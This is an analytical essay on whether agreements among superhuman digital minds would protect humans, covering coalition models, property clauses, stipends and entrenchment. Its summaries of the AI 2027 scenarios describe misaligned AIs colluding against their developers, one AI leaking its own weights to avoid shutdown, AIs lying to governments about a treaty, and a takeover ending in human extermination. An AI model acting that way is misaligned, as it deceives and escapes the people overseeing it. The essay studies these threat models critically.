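A law that protected everybody might keep humans safe even if the minds didn't care about them. Robin Hanson argued for this in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they want a place where prices are low and nobody will rob them, and they don't much mind what values the locals say they hold. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on what they owned. He developed the idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations. People today rarely consider killing retirees and taking their savings, partly because that would threaten laws and financial institutions that everyone else relies on.

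This argument has some force, since digital minds would need rules about property and broken promises even if every human were dead. But those rules needn't apply to humans. Courts in the nineteenth-century United States enforced contracts between settlers while the government took land from Native Americans, and the settlers' own property remained secure. Digital minds could draw an even clearer line, for example by recognizing only owners that run on computers, so that no digital party would have to worry about being excluded.

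A deeper objection is that all property inside a singleton exists at the singleton's discretion. Today, someone who owns a tenth of the world's companies can appeal to courts and police and, as a last resort, move abroad with some of the money. Under a singleton, the same agency would be both the final court and the police, and the owner would have no other country to move to. That agency could decide what shares bought before the compact were worth.

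A compact reduces this discretion, because the agency has to respect the terms that the parties gave it. But the terms protect the parties' property because each party would otherwise refuse to disarm, and that reason may not extend to humans. Hanson's argument works best if taking humans' property would inevitably damage somebody else's. If humans and digital minds owned shares in the same companies through the same funds, and the agency couldn't tell whose shares were whose, it would be hard to rob one group without alarming the other. But an agency powerful enough to be a singleton could probably find out who owned what.

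### Whether expelling the weak would frighten the rest

The remaining hope is that minds would protect humans for fear of setting a precedent. If three minds take the humans' share today, the weakest of the three may wonder whether the other two will take its share tomorrow. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin developed a model that can test this idea in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). They wrote about human rulers, so applying the model to digital minds is an extension of their work. Its rules are roughly these:

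- Each member of the ruling group has a fixed amount of power.
- Members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, who lose everything.
- The survivors can then do the same to one another, and no promise to stop is binding.
- Everyone wants first to survive and then to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

Expelling a member requires more than half of the total power. Two members of unequal power therefore can't stay together, because the stronger one will expel the other, but three members can. For example, if three minds have powers of 3, 4 and 5, expelling one requires more than 6, so no mind can do it alone. The minds with powers of 3 and 4 could together expel the strongest, but the mind with 4 would then expel the mind with 3. The weakest mind can foresee this, so it refuses. The other two pairs fail for the same reason, so all three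 minds stay.

If humans join with a power of 0.1, the total rises to 12.1, and expelling someone takes more than 6.05. The three minds have 12 between them, so they can expel the humans. None of them has to fear being next, because they know that they are stable as a group of three. If two of the minds instead kept the humans and expelled the third mind, the new group would be unstable. In a group of 3, 4 and 0.1, the mind with 4 would hold more than half of the 7.1 and would expel both of the others. The stronger mind could do the same in the other two combinations. The humans lose everything because they are too weak to help any of the minds.

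If humans have a power of 1.5, the result changes. The total is 13.5, and it takes more than 6.75 to expel anyone. Every possible group of three has enough power to expel the fourth member, but not all of these groups would be stable afterwards:

| Group | Total power | Half of the total | Strongest member | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (1.5), 3 and 4 | 8.5 | 4.25 | 4 | Yes |
| Humans (1.5), 3 and 5 | 9.5 | 4.75 | 5 | No |
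| Humans (1.5), 4 and 5 | 10.5 | 5.25 | 5 | Yes |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 6 | 5 | Yes |

Humans, mind 3 and mind 4 all prefer the group in the first row, because it has the smallest total power and each of them would hold the largest share there. Mind 4 would hold 47% of the power in that group but only 33% in the group of three minds. Together they expel mind 5, the strongest of the four.

The humans survive because mind 3 needs them to avoid being left alone with mind 4. They help only if their power is more than 1, since below that mind 4 would hold more than half of the group's total. But extra power doesn't always make them safer. If humans had a power of 6, they would be the strongest member, and the three minds would expel them.

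Whether humans would be included also depends on the number of minds. Acemoglu and his co-authors show that when all members are about equally powerful, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. A group of six such minds would shrink to three, but if humans joined as a seventh member with about the same power as each mind, all seven would stay. The fear of setting a precedent therefore protects humans when the group would be unstable without them. If the group is stable without humans, it can expel them without any mind fearing that it will be next, and this will usually be the case when humans are far weaker than every mind.

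The model assumes that expelling a party causes no losses, an assumption that matters most when humans are very weak. Expelling humans with a power of 0.1 raises the minds' combined share by only about 0.8% of the total. If this required a fight that destroyed 1% of everything, the minds would be better off leaving the humans alone. Minds would also have more reason to protect the weak if they didn't know how strong they would be later. A mind that might one day fall to 0.1 could want a rule that nobody may expel anyone, but the parties could write that rule to cover only one another.

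Binding promises change the outcome, but they may not help humans. In the case where humans have a power of 1.5, minds 3 and 4 together have 7, which is more than half the total of 13.5. If they can bind themselves never to attack each other, they can expel both mind 5 and the humans. Mind 3 no longer needs the humans as protection from mind 4, because the promise protects it. Mind 5 could try to break up this alliance by offering mind 3 more than a proportional share, so the final result isn't certain. But no such offer requires including humans.

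A binding promise among all four never to expel anyone would protect the humans. The humans and mind 5 would gladly sign it, but together they have only 6.5 of the 13.5 and can't force the others to sign. Humans may be safe if all the parties bind themselves before any smaller group does. But if the minds learn to make binding promises to one another first, they can guarantee their own safety and leave humans out. This second order seems more likely, since digital minds could check one another's promises long before humans could check any of them.

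### Two imagined compacts

Forecasters have written fictional scenarios that describe in some detail how AIs might reach such an agreement. These scenarios illustrate how the terms might depend on power, but they are not evidence of what would happen.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an American company's AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, are both misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers didn't intend. In 2028 they agree to support each other's interests against humans, while each urges its own country to arm against the other. In 2029 they propose ending the arms race by having both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which would supposedly want America, China and everyone else to flourish.

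Consensus-1 is a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. The treaty that humans read promised to protect them, but the AIs built Consensus-1 to carry out a different treaty. It has no rival. People enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income while its factories spread. In mid-2030 it decides that humans are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

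The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario that begins with three closely matched American companies instead of one clear leader. A misaligned American AI, Agent-4, expects its developers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China it allies with another misaligned AI, Deep-1, and they merge their operations, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout the Chinese company. Neither gains by betrayal, because each needs the other to have any chance against the United States. Deep-1 learns a great deal from Agent-4 and becomes Deep-2.

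A third AI, Elara-3, actually serves the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of weapons in many countries, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and Elara-3 will soon be far more capable than they are. In December 2027 they offer it a deal. Deep-2 would get 50% of space, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would manage the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 could also do as it likes with Earth, which the other two hardly care about.

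The three AIs then design their own Consensus-1, a treaty bot that enforces the deal, along with a public treaty that halts AI development and later only limits its speed. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips to be strong enough, and making chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The AIs are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have given Consensus-1 the right goals. It works, and humans go on to settle their quarter of space.

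### Why one deal protects humans

The two deals differ mainly because one of the negotiators in the second would have refused to abandon humans. In the race ending, the only AIs with any power both wanted humans out of the way, so neither would have lost anything by leaving out a real protective clause. In the later scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 had to satisfy Elara-3, which would probably have beaten them in a war. Humans couldn't verify the deal themselves, but Elara-3 understood it and told the White House about it. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out this kind of arrangement, in which an AI acts as a trustee for humans.

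Elara-3's side was the stronger one but accepted only a quarter of space. AI Futures Project explain that Elara-3 wanted to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the humans it served, preferred a smaller share to the risk of losing everything. If, as in Shulman and Bostrom's figures, 0.01% of all resources is 90% as good for humans as having everything, then a guaranteed 0.01% is as good for them as a 90% chance of everything, which is roughly the chance Elara-3's side had of winning. Elara-3 might therefore have accepted as little as 0.01%, even without counting the lives saved by avoiding war. Rivals who cared only about their average share would have settled for anything above 10%. A deal could therefore have given Elara-3's side anywhere from 0.01% to almost 90%, and humans could have done much worse than 25%.

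So the same fact means that protecting humans takes few resources and that humans are weak in negotiations. Deep-2's larger share came from its power. It had more computing power than Agent-4, and the Chinese leadership trusted it. Shulman and Bostrom say that setting weights by bargaining like this comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". They add that this approach gives no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of what the vulnerable could win by fighting.

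Even a successful trustee protects only the people it serves. In the second, more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, an aligned American AI called Safer-4, whose side has five times as much computing power as China, gets most of space for the United States and its allies. DeepCent-2, which negotiates for China, is capable enough for the job but cares nothing for China, and is willing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few extra percent of resources. The Chinese leadership fares no better in the 2026 scenario, where it falls after learning too late that Deep-2 has betrayed it.

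Humans could test whether a proposed compact really included them by asking which party would refuse to sign if the clause protecting them were deleted. If they couldn't name one, the clause would probably be there only to reassure them. It would also be suspicious if rival governments' AI advisers all suddenly recommended the same treaty, especially if those advisers alone would design the AI that enforces it. In both endings of *AI 2027* and in the later scenario, at least one government receives a false account of what the AIs have agreed.

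The similarity between the scenarios shouldn't count for much, because the 2026 scenario took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, although its author first tried other endings and ran into problems with them. He thinks the treaty could also have collapsed into a world war, and he chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, commented that the path from upheaval to a grand treaty felt a bit too fast and optimistic to him.

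### Whether AIs would cooperate like this

Some readers doubt that AIs would reach such a deal at all. Gatlen, who published a response to *AI 2027*, thinks the cooperation between Agent-5 and its Chinese rival is implausible. He accepts that both would have reasons to cooperate. His doubts are about carrying out the contract:

- The weaker AI can't tell whether the stronger one is cheating in the design of their successor, so it may demand more compensation for the risk than the stronger one will pay.
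- The two have to give a new mind exactly the goals they agree on, which requires a solution to the whole problem of AI alignment.
- An AI's values may be so entangled with the rest of its network that nobody can extract them and merge them with another's in a reasonable time. Gatlen puts the chance that this would take Agent-5 more than a year at about 90%.
- Long negotiations might alert humans or give other AIs time to overtake both.

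Gatlen calls his probabilities intuitions and says his knowledge of verifiable contracts is limited. His first point is still a serious problem for the race ending, because joint construction works best between near equals and the American AI in that ending is much stronger than the Chinese one.

His objections were to the earlier scenario and apply less to the 2026 one. The AIs there are closer in ability, and for the first few months they rely on physical measures that even humans can inspect, such as shutting down data centres. They also don't have to merge their values, because their Consensus-1 only has to enforce a division of space, though interpreting and defending that division for a very long time would still be hard. A compact that lists shares is therefore more believable than one that creates a single mind with everyone's goals, and it gives humans a more definite claim.

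If AIs couldn't cooperate in these ways, humans wouldn't necessarily be safer. Gatlen suggests that the two AIs might prefer a kind of Russian roulette. Suppose a fight would destroy both of them half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40% of the time and DeepCent 10%. They could instead agree to a lottery with an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5, which would double each one's chance of survival. Gatlen admits that this contract would also be hard to enforce, since each AI would need to be sure that the loser was really gone. If it worked, the winner wouldn't have to satisfy anyone else, and humans would get only what that one mind wanted to give them.

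## What a clause protecting humans would have to say

Even if one of the digital parties insists on a clause protecting humans, loose wording could let the common agency follow it to the letter and still give humans nothing. The clause could promise humans a share of all resources, a fixed amount of them, a territory, a list of rights or a veto.

### Five kinds of promise

A fixed share stops humans from falling behind as the economy grows. If they own 0.01% of everything and the total grows a thousandfold, their holdings do too. But the total is hard to define. Winston Groom, who wrote the novel *Forrest Gump*, had a contract for 3% of the film's net profits, but the studio's accounts showed a loss on a film that had taken more than $600 million. An agency could likewise pay humans 0.01% of all "income" and arrange for digital minds to have no income on paper. Matter and energy would be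 harder to hide than income, so the clause could promise a share of those instead.

Location matters too, since a galaxy that humans can never reach is worth little to them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total utilitarianism counts well-being equally wherever and whenever it occurs, so utilitarian minds could take the distant galaxies and leave humans the nearby stars.

A fixed amount is easier to check, because people know whether a payment has arrived, and it protects them if the total shrinks. But if digital minds bid up the price of land and energy a hundredfold, $10,000 will buy only as much of either as $100 buys today. The parties could avoid this by stating the amount in kilowatt-hours and hectares, but that would limit humans to whatever seemed generous at the signing. A guarantee from 1900 might have included plenty of coal and no antibiotics. David Mathers raises a related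 doubt in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, written for Arb Research. He notes that Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that future humans might have new ways to live extremely well that use a lot of resources. An amount that looked lavish at the signing could then be a small part of what people could benefit from.

A stipend also protects humans only while the agency keeps paying it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that AI capable of ignoring human property rights could set human incomes at any level, including zero. Humans would be somewhat safer owning power stations than receiving money from them, because the agency could stop payments more easily than it could seize a power station.

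A reserved territory would let humans support themselves and would stop digital minds from outbidding them for land. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that two parallel economies on one finite planet might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, unless the AI economy operated entirely in space. Even if the clause reserved the Earth for humans, it would also have to protect their sunlight, because digital minds could otherwise surround the Sun with solar collectors and let the Earth freeze without entering human territory.

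Rights can protect individual humans from one another as well as from digital minds, whereas a few human leaders could keep a share or a territory for themselves. Negative rights, which only require others not to interfere, are probably the easiest to grant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for giving digital people negative rights, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans, though it also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier. Negative rights wouldn't be enough for humans, because even if everyone had the right to own property and not to be killed, anyone could still buy all the farmland, and people who owned nothing could go without food.

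Rights to resources would fill this gap, but they can conflict. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should have inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist. If every new copy of an AI acquired that right, the copies could gain a legal claim to the energy that humans needed.

A veto could protect humans from dangers that the clause's drafters did not foresee. But it can only block decisions, so it would not help if rising prices reduced the stipend's value without anyone deciding anything. Humans might also struggle to use it. A legislature that ran a thousand times faster than humans and passed 200 laws a year by its own clock would pass about 550 every calendar day. People would need AI advisers to tell them which laws mattered, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade.

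A clause that combined several of these promises would be harder to evade. For example, humans could own the Earth, the sunlight that reaches it, and a share of matter and energy elsewhere, and have a veto only over decisions that affect this property. The digital parties would also be more likely to accept this narrow veto than a veto over everything they do.

### How an equal stipend shrinks

Suppose the clause entitles every person to an equal share of a public fund that pays out $100 trillion a year. With ten billion humans and nobody else, each person gets $10,000. If a trillion digital minds then acquire an equal claim, the fund has 1.01 trillion claimants and each gets about $99, even though nobody has broken the clause or changed its wording. This could happen quickly, since a population of ten billion digital minds that doubled every month would pass a trillion in under seven months.

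The fund would need about $10,100 trillion a year to keep paying everyone $10,000. Taxes on the new minds would cover little of this if their wages fell to the cost of running them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that an equal stipend would have to fall below what a human needs to live. Giving the money to those who benefit most would be no better for humans, because the amount that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

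Mathers objects that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others can't claim, and few people consider this unjust, so a state could pay humans more if they need more. If a human needs $5,000 a year and a digital mind needs $10, the fund can support ten billion humans and a trillion digital minds for $60 trillion. But supporting the same number of humans and five trillion digital minds would take the whole $100 trillion, and a digital population that doubled every month would grow from one trillion to five in about ten weeks. After that, the agency would have to decide whose needs came first.

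Mathers also complains that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to support than humans. He may be right, but even if each digital mind also needed $5,000 a year, just ten billion of them would use up the fund.

The agency can prevent this by treating humans and digital minds unequally. If it reserves half the fund for humans, each human gets $5,000 no matter how many digital minds there are. If there were a trillion digital minds, each would get $50 from the other half.

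The clause could also limit reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people producing a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict this, because it would otherwise soon bankrupt any welfare system. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or obtain a permit from a limited quota. A $200 bond invested at 5% would indefinitely support a digital mind that needs $10 a year. Such limits have to start early, since capping the population at a trillion would still leave everyone with only $99.

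An equal stipend also requires a way to count minds. In *how robots and monsters might break* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes "fission/fusion monsters", which can divide into separate individuals and later merge. Such a being could become a million claimants the day before a payment and a single one the day after. Schwitzgebel contrasts it with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which enjoys cookies so much more than we do that a morality of maximizing pleasure would give it all of them. Inviolable individual rights seem to protect us from the utility monster, but they are vulnerable to a being that can multiply the number of individuals. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that copies and merges itself at will. Reserving a share for humans as a group makes this question less urgent,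 but then the agency has to know who is human.

### Who counts as human

People may one day be able to upload themselves, and Bostrom and Shulman think a person could survive as an emulation. If the clause excludes uploaded people, anyone who uploads to escape a fatal illness loses its protection. If nearly everyone eventually uploads, the agency could comply with the clause while protecting only the few who don't. But if the clause includes uploaded people without limiting their claims, one of them could make a billion copies and claim a billion stipends. The simplest solution is to give each uploaded person a single claim, which they must share with their copies.

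Enhancement raises a similar problem. Bostrom and Shulman want everyone to have the option of "posthuman" development, but a clause that covered only unmodified humans would stop protecting anyone who took it. The agency would also have to decide how much modification was too much. A pacemaker surely shouldn't matter, but a memory implant larger than the brain might. It would be safer to protect everyone alive at the signing, whatever they later become. A definition based on resemblance to humans would be risky, because the bioengineered creatures at the end of *AI 2027* might satisfy it.

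If the clause protected only people alive at the signing, it would expire when the last of them died. It therefore has to cover children born later, but giving each child a new claim on the digital minds' resources would reward humans for having more children. The clause could instead guarantee every child's safety and leave humans to provide for their children from a fixed human share of resources.

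Bostrom and Shulman also consider including the dead. People can carry out a dead person's wishes, promote their values or perhaps build a more or less accurate replica of them, so there is some case for treating past generations as equal beneficiaries. Bostrom and Shulman find it "very plausible" that the dead should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, of whom roughly 8 billion are alive. Equal shares would therefore leave the living with about 7% of what humanity received and give control of the other 93% to whoever interpreted the wishes of the dead.

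### Who may complain, and who judges

If humans aren't a party to the agreement and only parties can complain of a breach, the agency could break the clause openly and nobody would have to answer for it. The clause should therefore let any human complain. It should also appoint digital guardians to complain on humans' behalf, because people may not notice a breach or understand it in time.

The clause would also have to say who is liable for a breach. If a digital mind poisons a river and then merges with a thousand others, it isn't obvious who should pay. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", which are organizations run by AIs that need the organization's resources to keep operating. A judge could fine an A-corp without working out which copy did the damage, and the AIs running it would have a reason to prevent another breach because fines would drain those resources.

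The agency shouldn't judge alleged breaches, since it would often be the accused. An independent judge, such as a neutral AI arbiter, would also need clear standards. Bostrom and Shulman observe that a lack of objective standards for what counts as a breach hinders various treaties today. Drafters can supply such standards by guaranteeing something measurable, such as 99% of the sunlight that the Earth received in 2020. A guarantee of "a decent environment" would leave almost everything to the judge's discretion.

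Delay would favour the digital minds, which could experience decades during a month-long hearing and use them to finish whatever the humans were complaining about. A complaint should therefore suspend the disputed activity until the judge decides. The parties would probably accept this only for irreversible actions, because otherwise any one of ten billion people could halt their economy with a complaint.

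### How much humans should get

Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for humanity in a good outcome:

- Everybody should get at least "a fantastically good life", with the option of posthuman development.
- Everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of all resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no aliens have a claim to them.
- Incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%, with a broad distribution.

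A quadrillionth of everything would give each person the equivalent of 6,000 stars, based on Bostrom's estimate in *Superintelligence* that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars. For ten billion people, this would total 0.001%, a tenth of the 0.01% that humans would receive under Shulman and Bostrom's Policy C. If humans received 10%, each person would get about 60 million stars.

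These promises have weaknesses too. The agency could keep people in a permanent drugged bliss and call it a fantastically good life. Giving every new person a quadrillionth would eventually become impossible, because a population of ten billion growing by 1% a year would reach a quadrillion in less than 1,200 years. Without the condition about broad distribution, a single human who owned 10% of everything would satisfy the 10% level.

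Bostrom and Shulman offer the figures as tentative proposals about what humans ought to get, not as results of a calculation or predictions of what digital minds would offer. They call the cases for the three levels "plausible but decreasingly strong", so they have the least confidence in the 10%, and they say they aren't ready to "officially" endorse any of their propositions. One of the two described the list as "the wreckage of an abandoned book project" in a reply to Zack M. Davis's critique, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*.

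### Whether human privilege is fair

When the agency reserves half the fund for humans, a human gets a hundred times as much as a digital mind. The charge that this resembles racial supremacy has a historical basis. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people once widely accepted similar positions and used them to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

Two principles that Shulman and Bostrom discuss make this charge hard to dismiss. Both concern beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience:

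- **Substrate non-discrimination:** such beings have the same moral status if they differ only in the material that implements their minds.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** such beings have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

An emulation of a human brain might satisfy both conditions. The agency then couldn't give it a lower status for running on silicon or having no parents, and humans wouldn't be entitled to privileges for having created it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that we probably owe more to AIs we create than to human strangers, if those AIs are similar to humans in morally relevant ways. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, who has to obey society's rules but can't vote, own property or choose to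 enter a binding contract. A clause that reserved all such rights for humans would put every humanlike digital mind in her position.

Mathers argues that the substrate principle is misnamed because it applies only to beings with the same conscious experience. Someone who thinks consciousness requires biological neurons can therefore accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer a way to avoid the dispute about consciousness. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they count a being as a person if it has the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, and they argue that neither capacity requires consciousness. They don't think today's AI systems have these capacities.

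But equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman note that a younger patient may have a stronger claim to a life-saving treatment than an older one, because the younger one will benefit more, and that parents may have special duties to their own children. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that artificial persons would have different claims than humans do, because they could copy themselves, merge, restore earlier versions and survive indefinitely. Shulman and Bostrom add that some digital minds would differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. But they concede that such differences can't justify treating emulations worse than humans, or neglecting minds whose needs matter more than ours.

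A better defence is that a compromise such as Policy C hedges against choosing the wrong moral theory. The compromise becomes harder to defend later, when the agency has to enforce it on minds that never agreed to it and could benefit more from the humans' share. Shulman and Bostrom think human property and privileges could still be defensible then, partly because preserving them would reduce conflict.

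The compromise matters less if super-beneficiaries never exist, and Mathers questions some of the reasons for expecting them. He points out that digital minds could greatly outnumber humans without being any better at turning resources into well-being. He also doubts that some minds could feel more intense pleasures than others. Reproduction and intense pleasure are only two of the nine paths that Shulman and Bostrom describe, so these objections weaken their case without refuting it. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), many experts thought super-beneficiaries were implausible in the near term, but a significant minority gave them a non-trivial probability. Even without super-beneficiaries, a trillion ordinary minds with equal claims would be enough to exhaust the stipend.

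Davis doesn't think super-beneficiaries are needed to justify the compromise. He thinks a world with 99.99% paperclips and 0.01% for humans would be excellent by the standards of both a paperclip maximizer and ordinary people, if they could make the deal and know they had made it. His main criticism is that the language of rights assumes minds like ours. He imagines AIs that a political campaign trains to win votes and that keep posting after the election. Being silenced might feel to them the way being unable to breathe feels to us, so a human right to free speech would be a poor guide to what they need.

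Minds designed to defend human privileges could have the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that shaping a child's desires before birth might be wrong even if the child later approved. But they argue that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a "light touch" respect for humans needn't cause inner conflict. If designers instead made the minds' loyalty to humans as strong as the campaign AIs' urge to post, the minds might suffer whenever humans agreed to give something up.

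Shulman and Bostrom's most useful test is whether we would accept the same rule for humans who could copy themselves. Requiring a bond before anyone makes a copy restricts reproductive freedom, but it seems to pass because the burden falls on whoever chooses to make the copy. Permanently paying copies a hundredth of what everyone else gets is harder to defend, since the copies didn't choose to exist. Later generations of digital minds are therefore more likely to uphold a clause that relies on limits to copying than one that relies on unequal payments.

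## How later amendments could remove the protection

Founders can't foresee everything, so a compact meant to last needs a procedure for changing its terms. Whoever controls that procedure can use it to take the humans' share legally. Drafters usually guard against this by entrenchment, making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules or formally impossible to change. Human legislatures have found several ways around entrenchment, and digital minds would find some of them much easier to use.

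### Thresholds and copied voters

The most common way to entrench a clause is to require a supermajority to change it. Suppose every human and every digital mind has one vote, and changing the protective clause takes 75% of all votes. Even if all 8 billion humans object, the change passes once 24 billion digital minds support it, because they then have 75% of the 32 billion votes. If the number of digital minds starts at one million and doubles every month, it reaches 24 billion in about 15 months.

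A higher threshold doesn't help much. If $H$ humans all object and the threshold is a fraction $t$, the change needs

$$D = H \, \frac{t}{1-t}$$

digital minds. That is 72 billion for a 90% rule, 792 billion for a 99% rule and about 8 trillion for a 99.9% rule. A population that doubles every month passes these marks after roughly 16, 20 and 23 months. Moving from 75% to 99% would therefore gain humans about five months, and it would let any group with just over 1% of the votes block improvements that everyone else wanted.

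Shulman and Bostrom note that ordinary democratic principles would entitle such a majority to control transfer payments and the whole system of property rights.

Humans are safer if the digital minds disagree with one another. Under the 75% rule, opponents can't remove the protection while more than a quarter of the digital minds side with humans, however much the population grows. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar, in which society would create a supermajority of digital minds who live well, want to preserve the arrangement, and would pass that attitude on to the successors they design. But a friendly majority lasts only as long as its opponents don't outbreed it. If opponents are a tenth of all digital minds and double every month, while the defenders double every two months, opponents make up three quarters after nine and a half months, even if nobody changes their mind.

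### Shared votes, group votes and human consent

Humans would have the same problem if they could duplicate themselves. Shulman and Bostrom expect that constitutions would then change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For instance, somebody who made copies might have to share their voting power with them. A mind that made 999 copies would leave itself and each copy with a thousandth of a vote, so it would gain no political power by copying itself.

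This rule depends on what counts as a copy. A party could build an entirely new kind of mind that reliably votes as the party wants, and claim that it duplicates nobody. The rule could instead cover every mind that anyone creates, but then later generations of digital minds would have only fractions of their ancestors' votes, while a human baby would presumably grow up to have a full one. The parties would also have to bargain over starting weights before freezing them. If a million digital minds had to share a million votes forever, they would together hold about one vote in 8,000, and no digital party would sign.

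Bostrom and Shulman think the law might limit the political power of minds created by illegal mass replication, even if those minds have the same moral status as others, because this would reduce the incentive to create them. The rule would be harsh on the copies, who broke no law themselves.

Another approach is to give votes to groups. Humans and three founding lineages might have one vote each, with three of the four votes needed to pass an amendment. A lineage of a trillion minds would then have the same voting power as a lineage of ten. But the three lineages could outvote humans from the start, so group voting protects humans only if every amendment requires the human vote. It also gives lineages a reason to dispute which groups get a vote, since a lineage could split in two and ask for a vote for each half.

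The most direct remedy is to require human consent for any change to the protective clause, however the digital minds vote. Digital minds then couldn't change the clause by copying themselves to gain votes. But if a bare majority of humans could consent for everybody, the digital minds could, for example, take 40% of the human share and divide the other 60% among the 51% of humans who voted yes. Each of those people would end up about 18% richer than before, and the other 49% would get nothing. A better rule would require each person's consent before their own portion could be reduced. The United States Constitution similarly prevents any state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent.

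Consent also offers less protection if others can manipulate it. Powerful AIs might persuade people to agree to almost anything, and someone could edit an uploaded human's preferences before a vote. As a general safeguard against bad edits, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. A compact could require consulting the saved version before counting the edited mind's vote.

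### Repeal in two steps

A clause that requires human consent may still have a hole in it. Suppose the founding terms include these articles:

1. Humans own 0.01% of all matter and energy.
2. Nobody may amend Article 1 without human consent.
3. Except where Article 2 applies, three quarters of all votes can amend anything.

Article 2 prevents the digital minds from amending Article 1 directly. But it protects only Article 1, not itself, so they can repeal it with three quarters of the votes and then amend Article 1 by the same majority. Both steps follow the rules, and humans never get to vote on the terms that apply to them.

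In the chapter *Omnipotence and Immutability* of *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1990) points out that the US Senate provision has this form, because no other clause protects it in the way that it protects the states. Three quarters of the states might repeal it and then strip one state of its senators. A court could reply that the provision implicitly protects itself, since it would be nearly useless otherwise. Suber thinks the wording doesn't settle the matter and that there are good policy arguments for both readings. Humans under a compact would be unwise to trust the courts to resolve this question, even if a small state might be content to.

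The gap closes if the entrenching rule also covers itself, which is called self-entrenchment. Suber gives the model wording "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". Article 2 should therefore forbid amending Article 1 or Article 2 without human consent.

Courts have upheld rules of this type. The law of New South Wales required a referendum to abolish the upper house of the state parliament or to repeal the referendum requirement itself. In the early 1930s a government tried to do both by ordinary legislation. The courts stopped it in the *Trethowan* case, and the upper house still exists. Suber concludes that in Britain's former colonies and dominions a parliament can't bind its successors irrevocably but can make things difficult for them.

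Suber also invented *Nomic*, a game in which changing the rules is a move. It opens with 16 "immutable" rules and 13 "mutable" ones. Players can amend an immutable rule only after voting to "transmute" it into a mutable one, and Rule 109 requires that vote to be unanimous. Rule 109 is itself on the immutable list, so removing the unanimity requirement also takes a unanimous vote, and the simple trick against Article 2 fails here. No rule is permanently fixed, though, since players who all agree can change anything, including the rule that they must obey the rules.

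A majority may also be able to get around the protection by changing who can vote. Rule 105 lets every player vote, but no immutable rule defines who is a player. A majority could perhaps pass a mutable rule that Ann, who keeps voting no, is no longer a player, and then transmute any rule it likes by unanimous vote, though the game's judge might disallow this. In a compact, the equivalent would be to redefine "human" by an ordinary vote. The self-entrenched part therefore has to include everything the protection relies on, such as the definition of a human, the method of recording consent, the make-up of the voting body and the choice of judges.

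It should also settle which rule prevails when two conflict. Lawyers usually assume that a later rule overrides an earlier one of equal rank, so a new article on "efficient use of matter" might partly repeal Article 1 without mentioning it. *Nomic* guards against this by making immutable rules always override mutable ones and by counting a transmutation only if the proposal states it explicitly.

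Even perfect wording can't guarantee that a clause will last. Suber contrasts two theories of legal change. In one, a new rule is valid only if older rules authorize it, so a clause that completely forbids its own amendment can never be repealed. In the other, which he prefers and takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, rules are valid because people and officials accept them. If they accept the repeal of an unamendable clause, then in practice they have repealed it, even if that involves a contradiction.

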